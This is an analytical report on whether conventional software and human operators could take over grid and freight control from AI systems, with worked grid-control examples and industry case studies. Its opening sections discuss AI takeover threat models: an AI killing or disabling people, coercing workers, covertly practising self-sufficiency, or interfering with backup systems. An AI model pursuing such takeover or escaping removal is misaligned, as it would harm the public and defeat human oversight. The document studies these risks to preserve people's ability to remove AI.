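# Whether conventional software and human operators could replace AI infrastructure controllers

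## The leverage argument and how grids and freight are controlled

Electricity grids and freight networks run on a mixture of automatic equipment, software and human judgement. On a grid, small devices beside the machinery react to trouble within a second, control-room programs adjust power stations every few seconds or minutes, and people supervise the system and plan ahead. Railways, trucking firms and airlines divide the work in a similar way. Conventional software follows rules or equations that people wrote. An AI controller is a learned system whose outputs determine, directly or in practice, how equipment, vehicles or crews operate.

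Operators may one day have to remove an AI controller because it has failed or because they no longer trust it. Conventional software, people, or both would then have to do its job. How well these substitutes would work matters to a dispute in AI safety about whether people depend on AI more than AI depends on people. In this dispute, leverage is the power one side has because withdrawing its services would hurt the other.

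### The argument and its holders

The argument has five steps.

1. AI systems need electricity, and they need hardware that wears out.
2. People run the power stations and make the hardware.
3. People therefore have leverage over AI, since an AI that killed or disabled them would lose its own supply.
4. If AI comes to run the supply, the leverage reverses. People would then suffer if the AI stopped working or if they had to remove it.
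5. The reversal fails if a substitute can do the AI's job well enough.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defends one part of the leverage argument, that people have leverage now. Its post responds to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes losing a conflict with a powerful AI as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The group argues that an AI that did this today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants, replace the parts that break and manufacture the replacements. AI processors last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones has only a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world, with much of the know-how in engineers' heads.

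A clever enough AI might work out how to run all this alone. AI Impacts replies that it would be risking its existence on skills it had never tried, and that people would notice it practising, because an AI learning to make chips or maintain its own grid is much easier to spot than one lying about its aims. It might instead coerce or persuade the workers it needs, but they are numerous and live in many countries. The group concedes that this would deter only an AI with long-term goals, for which survival matters. A reader points out a bigger gap in a comment on the post: the AI would need people for some time, but how long depends on partial workarounds that the post barely explores. The argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that an AI would exterminate people suddenly, but much weaker reason to rule out anything slower.

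Humans would lose this kind of leverage entirely if AI became self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, describes this possibility in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Being able to do the work humans do would not be enough. If people still built and maintained the power plants, for example, an AI able in principle to do that work might struggle to get robots into place before its grid failed. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

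Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagrees with Cotra by decades. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about whether robots are limited more by their brains or their bodies. Cotra leans towards brains, which are improving fast. Lee points to durability, repair costs and the knowledge that workers never write down. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong commercial incentive to train AI on the tasks that depend on such knowledge.

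Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to track that number as it falls, because once it reaches a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain the AI.

### When people cannot do without AI

People could lose the ability to do without AI long before AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning able to do without people. AI would become indispensable if it did just one essential job that nobody else could take over in time, whereas to survive alone it would need robots for mines, chip factories and every repair in between.

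Lee himself expects automation to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest. If a grid company automated this way, keeping its line crews but letting its dispatchers go, the AI would still need the crews to repair the lines, and the crews could not balance the grid. Each side could then hurt the other badly, so people would keep their leverage but gain little from it. Cotra considers a similar outcome possible on a larger scale, with AI systems taking and keeping control while they still depend on people for key physical tasks.

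The fullest case for the reversal is *Takeover Not Required*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose essays represent the views of their individual authors. *Takeover Not Required* argues that AI will not have to seize infrastructure, because people will hand it over willingly and will by default miss any chance to take it back. The reason it gives is that competition favors firms that do not insist on understanding their AI. In its example of two investment firms with equally good trading AIs, the firm that follows its AI blindly makes far more trades, and more money, than the one that stops to study each recommendation.

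The essay argues that once AI is in place, unplugging it does more harm with each generation. If AI lets a hospital save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred, removing it would mean a hundred preventable deaths a week, even though everyone had recently accepted the lower figure. The essay also doubts that governments could agree on a shutdown. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute, but after an outcry, President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky similarly takes little comfort in the fact that people could unplug the servers.

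The point about political will is persuasive. But the hospital example assumes that the hospital can go back to saving 100 patients, which requires the staff, equipment and habits of the older method to still be there. If they are gone, removing the AI would lead to more deaths than the essay counts. If conventional software could save 190 of the 200 patients, it would lead to far fewer. The harm from unplugging an AI therefore depends on how much better the AI is than the best substitute still in working order, and need not grow with each generation.

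### Four tests for a substitute

That gap has several dimensions, and a substitute can do well on one and badly on another.

- **Share:** how much of the service can it carry?
- **Speed:** how soon after the AI's removal can it start?
- **Endurance:** for how long can it keep going?
- **Independence:** would it still work if the AI, and everything the AI supplies, were gone?

Share, speed and endurance together determine the total service lost. If D is the demand at each moment and S is what the substitute delivers, the loss is the sum of (D − S) × time until full service returns.

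A hypothetical region has a steady demand of 10,000 megawatts (MW). Substitute A starts after half an hour of total blackout and then carries 95% of demand for ten days. The blackout leaves 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) undelivered, and the 5% shortfall adds 500 × 240 = 120,000 MWh, for a total of 125,000 MWh. Substitute B starts after six hours of total blackout but then carries all demand, so it leaves 60,000 MWh undelivered, less than half as much as A.

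The measure is crude. Six hours without any power can kill people who would be unharmed by ten days of rotating cuts, and a grid that has lost all power is hard to restart. The measure also misses losses when the power stays on but electricity costs more. Still, it guards against judging a substitute only by its first hour.

Independence can't be added to the sum, because a substitute that depends on the AI may deliver nothing. A backup program depends on the AI if it takes its demand forecasts from it, and so does a dispatcher who for years has only approved the AI's proposals. A hostile AI might also interfere with the substitute directly.

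### The grid's ladder of timescales

The speed test is severe for electricity, because supply has to match demand continuously. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, likens each of the continent's four separate grids to a single large machine. All the generators in a grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

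No single controller keeps the two in balance. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a hierarchy of decisions in time, in which each level optimizes within limits set by the level above.

| Control | Typical timescale | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Fractions of a second | Disconnect faulty equipment; some also cut off customers when frequency falls too far | At the equipment |
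| Generator governors | Milliseconds to seconds | Raise or lower a plant's output as frequency changes | At the power plant |
| Automatic generation control (AGC) | Every 4 to 10 seconds | Brings frequency and exchanges with neighbours back to schedule | Control room |
| Economic dispatch | About every 5 minutes | Sets the output of each running plant at least cost | Control room or market operator |
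| Unit commitment and forecasting | Hours to days ahead | Predicts demand and selects the plants to switch on | Utility or market operator |

A protection relay is a local device that disconnects faulty equipment within a fraction of a second, without waiting for a control room. *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development* (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021), a paper for the US Department of Energy, explains why it is local: long-distance communication is too slow and unreliable for many controls that must act in under a second, so the fast ones work from local measurements and most wide-area controls only supervise.

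Governors follow the same principle. NERC compares them to cruise control in a car. Each one senses the local frequency and adjusts its generator's output to counter any change. A fixed ratio between the change in frequency and the change in power, called droop, makes generators across the grid share the work in proportion. When frequency falls, the spinning mass of the machines also releases some of its stored energy, which slows the fall.

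ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course from the Texas grid operator, shows how these defences act in sequence. Generators begin to respond automatically at 59.983 Hz. At 59.85 Hz a faster reserve acts within a quarter of a second (15 cycles). At 59.70 Hz relays disconnect customers that have agreed to be cut off, within half a second. None of these responses depends on a control room, so they would all still work if an AI controller there were removed, provided that the AI did not also hold the devices' settings. But the generators' governors only stop the frequency from falling further, and a slower control has to return it to normal.

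The energy management system (EMS), the control-room software for a transmission grid, handles that slower control. According to NERC, its main purpose is to keep operators aware of the state of the grid and let them control devices remotely. It relies on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that gathers measurements from remote equipment and sends commands to it. SCADA measurements arrive every two to four seconds, according to a 2023 article by Jay Giri on real-time grid management. Other EMS programs use these imperfect readings to estimate conditions across the whole network, typically every 10 to 30 seconds, and simulate what would happen if a line or a power plant failed. Operators then decide how to respond to the results.

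AGC is the exception. This software adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold grid frequency and scheduled exchanges, and Giri calls it the only closed-loop application in the EMS, which means that its commands go out without a person's approval. Its central calculation is short. Each control area computes its area control error (ACE), in megawatts. Without some small corrections, the formula is:

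ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that expresses how much the area must help when frequency strays. In NERC's example, B is −50, the area has arranged to import 300 MW but is importing 310 MW, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. A dispatcher could do this on paper, but doing it every four seconds and dividing the correction among many plants is harder. Even so, NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) allows for manual as well as automated dispatch at this level.

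Economic dispatch calculates, typically every five minutes, how much each running plant should produce. It minimises the total cost of production while matching output to demand, keeping each plant within its own range and preventing any transmission line from carrying too much. In Texas the results include a target output for each plant, reserve assignments and prices. AGC, which ERCOT calls load frequency control, bases its four-second instructions on those targets. If economic dispatch stopped, AGC could keep using the last targets until demand had moved so far that the plants under its control had no more room to adjust. A mediocre substitute for economic dispatch would first raise costs, by running more expensive plants in place of cheaper ones, and would threaten supply only when lines overloaded or reserves ran short.

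Unit commitment is the calculation, hours to a day ahead, of which power plants should be switched on. Lecture slides by Steven Low of Caltech place it 12 to 36 hours before delivery. The US energy regulator FERC explains that large plants need to be started well in advance and their owners may have to arrange fuel. The calculation therefore relies on a forecast of demand, including, for example, extra air conditioning on a hot day. The harm from a bad forecast appears only the next evening, when a plant that is needed is cold and no later stage of control can start it in time.

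In workshop slides by Brian Johnson, autonomous controls cover cycles to seconds, and operators respond over tens of minutes to hours. The fastest and slowest levels of control therefore look manageable for a substitute. No person could replace a governor, but a governor is a simple local device that doesn't need AI. Unit commitment is complicated, but there are hours to do it another way. AGC and economic dispatch are harder to replace because they cover a whole region and allow only seconds or minutes.

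### Freight

Freight has similar levels of control, with looser timing. Vehicle control, such as steering a truck or flying an aircraft, works in fractions of a second. Dispatch assigns loads, vehicles and crews over minutes to hours. Routing sets the paths and the order of stops, often for a day at a time, and network planning fixes depots, timetables and fleets over weeks to years. Goods can usually wait in a warehouse, unlike most electricity on a grid, so a slow substitute does less damage. Some delays still matter, because medicines spoil and an aircraft in the air has to land. Automation may also reach the levels unevenly. Lee pictures self-driving trucks that people still unload, and such a company could have plenty of loaders but nobody left who knew how to plan the routes.

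## Where AI has replaced older controls and where it has been added to them

A substitute can take over from AI only if it still works, and that depends largely on how the company introduced the AI. A company can layer AI on top of an older system that someone still maintains and that can run alone, or it can replace the older system and then retire it, neglect it or leave it without staff. Layering is much more common among the grid projects that operators have described publicly. In these projects, AI mostly forecasts, summarises and runs studies, while conventional software and people still issue the instructions. The clearer examples of AI acting alone come from batteries and home devices at the edges of the grid, and from a chemical plant, warehouses and freight brokers outside it.

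### How to tell them apart

A company that promises a "manual fallback" may mean a dispatcher who did the job last week or a binder that nobody has opened for years. Five questions help to separate the two:

- Does the older system still sit on equipment that the company controls, with a valid licence and live data?
- Does someone update its settings, and its model of the network, when the network changes?
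- Do staff regularly use it for real work, or at least run it beside the AI and compare the results?
- Does each shift have enough people who know how to use it?
- Does the AI advise a person, or does it act?

An AI is layered on an older system only if the answer to every question about that system and its staff is yes, regardless of whether the AI advises or acts. An AI can act without approval while a complete older system is ready to take over, as an aircraft's autopilot does when a practised pilot is in the seat. An AI that only advises can still have replaced its predecessor if the analysts who once did the work have left and the remaining staff accept whatever it recommends. Its outputs then decide what happens in practice, so it is an AI controller even though a person gives the final command.

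A company might renew a licence in days, but training a dispatcher takes much longer. An outdated program could be worse than none, because operators might trust its output in a crisis.

| Case | Advises or acts | Older method | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| California grid: summaries of outage reports | Advises | Operators can still read the reports | Layering |
| Texas grid: forecasts of battery charge and flexible demand | Advises | Conventional dispatch software still runs | Layering |
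| British grid: optimiser for instructions to power plants | Design stage | Present control-room systems still run | Too early |
| Central US grid: studies for connecting new plants | Advises | Conventional studies remain on offer | Layering |
| Santee Cooper, a utility: weather and demand forecasts | Advises | The utility is moving away from it | Leaning towards replacing |
| Entergy Louisiana, a utility: transformer failures and rerouting | Partly acts | Unknown | Unclear |
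| Battery trading and fleets of home devices | Acts | Often none existed | New dependence |
| Japanese chemical plant: valves on a distillation column | Acts | Operators and safety systems remain | Layering |
| Amazon warehouses: robot routes | Acts | Unknown | Unclear |
| C.H. Robinson, a freight broker: quotes and bookings | Acts on routine work | Smaller staff | Partial replacing |

Companies usually announce what an AI does but seldom mention what happened to the controls it displaced, so several of these interpretations are based on little evidence. Nearly all the grid cases are American or British, and grid companies elsewhere, notably in China, may have given AI more authority.

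### Advice in the control room

The project nearest to live grid operation is a pilot at CAISO, which runs most of California's grid. CAISO receives a stream of reports about equipment that is out of service. Many are in free text, and operators have to work out under time pressure what each one means for the grid. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on companies that transmit and distribute electricity, describes the pilot. The assistant being tested, OATI Genie, picks out key terms in the reports, matches outages against maps, weather and SCADA measurements, and gives operators its findings in ordinary language.

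CAISO and the vendor, OATI, presented the project at a trade conference in February 2026. The programme entry, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), advertises an account of how the partners deployed the software in an operating environment. It also advertises "agentic" functions, which usually means that software carries out several steps by itself. The entry does not specify the steps, and OATI sponsored the session, so the claim of an industry-defining leap warrants some caution.

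If the assistant stopped tomorrow, CAISO's operators could go back to reading the reports themselves, as they did until recently, though they would be slower. This could change even if no one gave the AI more authority, because the volume of reports could grow until operators could not read them all without the assistant. The assistant also has some influence already, because an operator who reads only its summary cannot respond to an outage that the summary leaves out.

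ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in use in Texas, neither of which sends instructions to power plants. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers who can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Each averages the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network provides additional forecasts for some extreme weather. Staff use the tools through an internal website to spot and analyse problems in the market, so a wrong forecast could mislead them.

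ERCOT is also developing a machine-learning program to find errors in market prices, most of which come from bad data fed into economic dispatch. The written rules it uses now are slow and can leave a problem undetected for more than six months. The new program could do much better. If ERCOT adopted it and later removed it, the delays would return, which would be expensive for traders but would not stop the dispatch program from running.

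Most of the applications in ERCOT's paper are possible future uses, and two of them show how a tool's design affects whether older software could take over from it. One is a learned model that would correct the output of ERCOT's existing program for predicting inertia, the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. The model would need the older program to keep running, so ERCOT would have an everyday reason to maintain it. The other would use machine learning to speed up security-constrained optimal power flow, a heavy calculation that looks for the cheapest operating plan that would survive the loss of a line or plant. ERCOT has to limit how many such studies it runs in real time. If operators came to depend on a much wider range of studies, the old solver could still work but be far too slow to supply them.

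Developers can reduce that risk by having a neural network propose an action and a physics-based program check it. Stewart and colleagues describe such hybrids as a way to get the speed of AI while staying within physical limits. This keeps some conventional software in constant use, but replacing the AI would take more than the checker, which can reject a dispatch that would overload a line without being able to find a better one.

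In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) is working with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's innovation lab X, on a "Grand Optimiser" for the instructions that the control room gives to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes the work as an overall design, a system architecture, a development plan and a mock-up of the interface. The design would coordinate several solvers for energy, reserves and other services, and fit into existing systems and workflows. Other partners are working on a scheduling adviser, a real-time predictor and methods of verification. There is no AI dispatcher yet, so NESO could still decide, while it is drawing up the architecture, whether its present tools will be able to run without the Grand Optimiser.

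EPRI, a research institute funded by the power industry, has working prototypes with a similar advisory role. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows a language-model application that answers questions about grid alarms and, since a 2026 update, suggests basic actions. The application keeps operational data separate from the language model, and a utility can run it on its own server without an internet connection. This would give the utility independence, since no distant vendor could switch the application off.

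EPRI's assistant for grid studies, Raphson, has more autonomy. An engineer sets an objective and approves a scope of work. A group of AI agents then configures simulations, fixes simple faults in the models and writes a report. Its protection agent's listed tasks include checking how relays coordinate and updating their settings. These are research trials, and engineers review the results. But through relay settings, planning work affects the fastest level of grid control. A relay can disconnect a faulty line without AI, yet if AI had chosen the settings of thousands of relays, engineers who removed the AI would be left with those settings and might have to recheck them all.

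### Forecasts

AI is most likely to start replacing older controls in forecasting, because learned models often forecast better and a forecast can look harmless. Stewart and colleagues report that machine learning now often outperforms classical statistical methods. They cite one study in which learned forecasts combined with live sensor data cut grid imbalances by up to 30%.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned electricity and water utility, is moving from traditional meteorological models to a learned weather model. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that in September 2026 the utility announced it would use Google's WeatherNext 2 to improve its demand forecasts. Google is also helping it build a forecasting model that accounts for the local climate created by two large artificial lakes. Tami Wilson, the chief financial officer, said that an error of one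 degree can shift demand by about 100 MW, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

Those figures show why a utility would want the better forecast and roughly what it would lose by going back. Raiford Smith of Google Cloud, who was promoting the new model, granted that physics-based forecasts do well for 24 to 48 hours and lose accuracy after that. Unit commitment usually happens 12 to 36 hours ahead, so the older models are good over most of the period in which a utility chooses its plants for the next day. Removing the AI would do more harm to decisions made several days ahead, such as buying fuel or scheduling maintenance.

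National weather services run physics-based models for many other users, so Santee Cooper could return to their forecasts even if it stopped using them for a while. But if the utility retired its own model for estimating local demand from the weather, or lost the staff who understood it, a weather forecast alone would not be enough to work out how many megawatts to buy.

Wilson said people would remain accountable and responsible for risk management. Utility Dive also reports that Santee Cooper will use AI agents to run multi-step processes autonomously, but the utility declined to say which ones, so they could be routine paperwork or something more important.

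### Where AI acts without approval

Entergy Louisiana is the strongest case in Stewart and colleagues' paper of AI closing the loop on a power network, meaning that the AI acts on its own output. Their description combines two jobs. One is predicting from smart meter data which transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them. The other is rerouting power and isolating problems automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages totaling more than 48,000 minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage.

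How far this counts as AI control depends on how much of the benefit came from the rerouting. When the AI forecasts a transformer failure, people carry out the repair, so losing the forecasts would mean more surprise failures over the following months. Automatic switching takes effect immediately, but utilities can also do it with written rules and ordinary sensors. The reported total combines the benefits of forecasting and switching, and no explanation is given of what would operate the switches without the AI.

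In regions such as California, utilities use AI to watch for fire near power lines. A high-risk warning can trigger corrective action, such as cutting power to a line or changing its protection settings. Stewart and colleagues argue that actions with serious consequences, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and a manual mode, while more automation is acceptable for a customer's energy report.

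AI often has more freedom on the customer's side of the meter. The white paper lists commercial products from Fluence and Dexter Energy that use AI to trade in electricity markets. It also lists products from Kraken that learn customers' habits and control smart devices to help the grid at peak demand. The list does not show how many companies use these products or how much authority each customer grants them. Still, requiring a trader to approve every battery bid, or a household to approve every change to a water heater, would defeat much of the purpose.

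Many of these services never had an older controller for AI to replace. Human operators never adjusted the batteries in 100,000 homes by hand, for example. A battery trader that lost its AI could submit simple bids by hand, though the owner would lose some profit. The grid operator's conventional dispatch program would still decide which bids to accept. Home devices need a safe setting stored on the device itself, such as a fixed charging timetable.

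The danger grows with the size of a fleet. If one company's software controls 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW each, together they can supply 500 MW, as much as a large power station. The grid's ordinary reserves would have to cover the gap if the batteries all stopped at once, and if they all fell back to the same timetable, they might start charging in the same minute. Grid operators can plan for either event if they know that the fleet exists and what its devices do when the vendor's instructions stop.

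The arrangement at data centres is more cautious. Emerald AI, whose software adjusts data centres' power use at a utility's request, told Utility Dive that it does not directly control utility or data centre operations. The utility and the data centre agree in advance on the maximum reduction, the notice period and the duration. Without this software, the utility could still request the reduction another way, though the data centre might carry it out more slowly or less precisely.

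A chemical plant in Japan provides the best evidence that AI can directly run heavy equipment while an older system remains in place behind it. In early 2022, Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning program control part of a distillation column for 35 days. The program had first been trained by trial and error on a simulator. It adjusted valves to keep the product within its quality limits and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because the existing automatic controls had not managed this part of the process well.

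ENEOS Materials, which took over the JSR business that ran the plant, formally adopted the system in 2023. The companies say it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. The plant's ordinary control system and its safety systems stayed in place, so the AI replaced the operators' manual work and not the existing automation. Operators could go back to controlling the valves themselves, but the plant would use more steam.

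Here AI has been added to the older controls, but its success could weaken operators' ability to use them, because operators who no longer adjust the valves every day get less practice. A distillation column is an easier case than a grid, because a plant can usually slow down or stop without disturbing its neighbours.

### Warehouses and freight brokers

Amazon announced in 2025 that a model called DeepFleet would coordinate the movements of its warehouse robots. It had just deployed its millionth robot, and it expected the model to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Robots move too often for a person to approve each route, so the model acts without waiting for approval.

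Amazon ran hundreds of thousands of robots before DeepFleet, so some earlier method could route them at large scale. If that software still runs and suits today's warehouses, going back to it might lose about the same 10% that DeepFleet gained. But if Amazon has since packed more robots into each building, or rearranged the floors around the new model, the old software might cause traffic jams. The 10% figure comes from comparing two working systems, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if Amazon returned to the earlier one five years later.

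Freight brokers match companies that have goods to move with trucking firms that have space. Their employees used to spend much of their time answering emails, quoting prices and booking appointments, and AI agents now do a good share of that work. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American brokers, shrank by roughly a fifth, from about 17,400 employees at the end of 2022 to about 13,800 at the end of 2024. The company has credited AI agents with much of its rise in productivity.

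AI has partly replaced staff at C.H. Robinson, but it does not account for the whole decline in headcount since 2022. Freight was in a long slump, management was cutting costs anyway, and some of the decline came before the agents did much work. Whatever the cause, if the agents stopped, the company would have about 3,600 fewer people than in 2022 to handle the emails, and those who remained might be more accustomed to difficult cases than to a flood of routine ones. Delay is usually tolerable in this business, though, and the company could still move urgent loads first, while customers could call trucking firms directly.

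Electricity companies have seen a similar change in customer service. Stewart and colleagues report that a chatbot at the British supplier Octopus Energy handles 44% of customer enquiries, equivalent to the work of 250 people. If the chatbot failed, customers would be left waiting on the phone, but the power supply would not be affected. Companies measure the labour that AI saves in customer service much more readily than they measure their ability to run a grid without AI.

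### How quickly reliance is growing

There is no public measure of how many grid functions AI controls or how many older systems utilities have retired because of it. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose the policies that govern them. According to Utility Dive, the commission warned of risk in a "growing dependency" on AI and said the actual extent of its use in utility operations "remains unclear".

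New York utilities' known uses of AI are mostly modest. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help find network capacity for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation. None of these uses would cause a blackout if it stopped. The commission's concern about dependency is therefore a reasonable warning about a trend, but it isn't evidence that New York's grid already depends on AI.

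Its inventory could become the first useful baseline, but its definition of AI may be too broad. The order counts any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this might include an ordinary economic dispatch program whose equations engineers wrote decades ago. A list of AI uses is also of little help in identifying substitutes unless each entry includes the older method and the date staff last ran it.

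Without a count, dated descriptions give a rough sense of direction. In August 2024, researchers led by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) still described machine learning as a possible future trusted partner for grid operators. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, was experimenting with AI by then, and *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cautioned that the technology's potential would take time to realize. A year later, ERCOT was using forecasting tools but described adoption as slow, partly because engineers found it hard to see how the models reached their answers. CAISO piloted an outage assistant in 2025, and a conference talk in February 2026 discussed its deployment. By September, Santee Cooper was planning to use autonomous agents for some of its processes.

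The announcements show a clear movement from analysis towards operations, but we can't use them to measure how fast it is happening, because each organisation chose what to announce and a conference audience prefers news of a launch to news of a cancelled project. Attitudes have changed too. Utility Dive quotes Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI as saying that executives who were sceptical of AI even five years ago now use it in innovative projects. Companies may still be able to do without those projects, however.

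A failed AI pilot normally leaves the older system in place, so a high failure rate keeps substitutes for AI in use for a while. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) cites figures from across the economy in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments and only 5% of pilot projects delivered lasting value. It attributes most failures more to a poor fit between business needs and what the organisation can do than to the technology. The figures aren't specific to utilities, and they may soon be out of date because AI is improving quickly.

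Old equipment also slows utilities' adoption of AI. Latitude Media's *The state of utility AI adoption* calls the industry's approach "aggressive incrementalism". In the article, Ruth Scotti, who formerly led innovation work at the Michigan utility Consumers Energy, explained that a solution with much richer data could overwhelm a utility's existing system. This problem could also give utilities a reason to remove older systems that cannot keep up, since they may have to do so to get the full benefit of their AI.

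Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting utilities' wider use of AI. One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. For now, this makes managers reluctant to give AI more control. If they gave it more control without solving the problem, returning to older methods would be harder, because the people taking over would have trouble working out which settings the AI had changed.

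### How layering turns into replacing

A company that has added AI to its older controls can end up replacing them without deciding to. For example, staff might stop consulting the old program because the AI works well, and a manager might then let its licence lapse because nobody uses it. When two experienced dispatchers retire, the company might fill only one post. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but the company's emergency plan may still list the old program as its fallback.

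Utilities can have a financial reason to drop older systems. Suppose that keeping an old forecasting system costs a utility $200,000 a year, and that the utility sees a 1% chance each year of needing it. Keeping the system pays only if it would save more than $20 million when needed. At Santee Cooper's highest figure of $100,000 an hour for emergency power, the system would have to prevent more than 200 hours of emergency purchases, so a manager could reasonably cancel it.

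The calculation leaves out the losses that customers bear in a blackout, which are much of its cost but do not appear in the utility's budget. It also leaves out the possibility that several utilities may have to withdraw the same vendor's AI in the same week. They would then all need emergency power at once, so the price one utility pays on an ordinary bad day would be a poor guide to what they would pay, and there might be no power left to buy.

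A network model can go out of date while the program that uses it still appears to work. The model records which lines and transformers exist, how they connect and how much power they can carry. If a random 1% of its entries went out of date each month, about 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴) would be out of date after two years. The program would still run, but its answer might send power through a line that no longer exists. Running the old program alongside the AI every week would expose many such errors while there was time to correct them.

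Small utilities may have the least say in whether AI replaces older controls or is added to them. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build AI themselves from those that buy products with built-in AI or install devices that contain it. Large companies can test several tools in their own laboratories, while small ones often buy a finished product, rely on outside firms to run it, and lack the bargaining power to have it changed. Many small utilities have also moved quickly to cloud services, partly because they face less regulation than large ones. The white paper found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and concluded that standards were unlikely to keep up.

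A small utility might therefore acquire an AI controller through an upgrade to software it already uses. The vendor might improve the forecasting module and later stop supporting the old one. Since every customer receives the same upgrade, hundreds of utilities could lose the old module as a substitute on the same date, before any of them had compared the two. If the vendor also hosts the product, a utility may have no copy of the old version on its own machines. Stewart and colleagues add that some of the companies now selling AI tools will not exist in the long term, which makes it unclear who would own and maintain their products.

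Devices at the edge of the grid can have a similar effect. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, a figure that includes devices without AI. The design lets meters forecast local demand or detect faults themselves, which reduces the need to do so centrally. If a utility then shut down its central forecasting or fault detection, removing the AI would mean rebuilding the central system or updating a very large number of meters.

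Replacement is harder to see in staffing than in software, because a company can lose a capability without dismissing anyone. Stewart and colleagues worry that growing complexity could condition people not to understand the grid on which AI itself depends. ERCOT has the opposite shortage for now, because it has long hired for knowledge of power systems and few of its staff are prepared to build machine-learning tools. That slows its adoption of AI, but it also means that ERCOT still employs people who understand the conventional methods. If a company filled such posts with AI specialists as they fell vacant, it would adopt AI faster but become less able to fall back on those methods.

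Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, plans to use an AI tool alongside its existing process for studying how new power plants would affect the network. These studies, which SPP must complete before a plant can connect, take 18 to 27 months. The tool, which SPP is developing with Hitachi and the chip maker NVIDIA, could shorten them by up to 80%. According to Stewart and colleagues, applicants will still be able to choose a conventional study, which also gives SPP a baseline for comparison.

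This is better than a fallback that exists only as written procedures, because engineers would keep doing conventional studies for paying customers. But an 80% reduction would cut the wait to roughly three and a half to five and a half months, and few developers would choose to wait two years instead. Once they stopped requesting conventional studies, SPP would have little reason to keep the engineers. To preserve the older method, SPP would have to run and pay for some conventional studies that no applicant had requested.

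## Running the grid with conventional software

Conventional software already runs most grids, so a utility that removed an AI controller soon after adopting it would mostly be returning to programs it had recently used. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021) lists the tools that North American operators depend on, including automatic generation control (AGC), reserve management programs, a state estimator, contingency analysis and market software. Engineers can build all of these from written equations. Operators also expect any new tool to let them take manual control if it malfunctions.

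These programs could run a grid like today's without AI at modest extra cost, most of it due to poorer forecasts. They would struggle on a grid whose owners had relied on AI for years to justify keeping smaller reserves, loading lines more heavily or installing less equipment.

### Correcting frequency

Relays and governors would keep working without AI, so automatic generation control (AGC) is the fastest program a utility would need. AGC uses the area control error, which is an area's net exports above schedule minus 10B times the deviation in frequency, where B is the area's frequency bias setting. The version in a NERC reliability standard (2013) also subtracts a correction for known meter error.

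Suppose an area with no scheduled imports or exports loses a 400 MW plant. Governors across the grid respond, and the frequency settles 0.02 Hz low. The area's own plants increase their output by 30 MW, and the other 370 MW flows in from its neighbours. If B is −150 MW per 0.1 Hz and the meters are accurate, the error is (−370 − 0) − 10 × (−150) × (−0.02) = −370 − 30 = −400 MW, equal in size to the lost plant's output.

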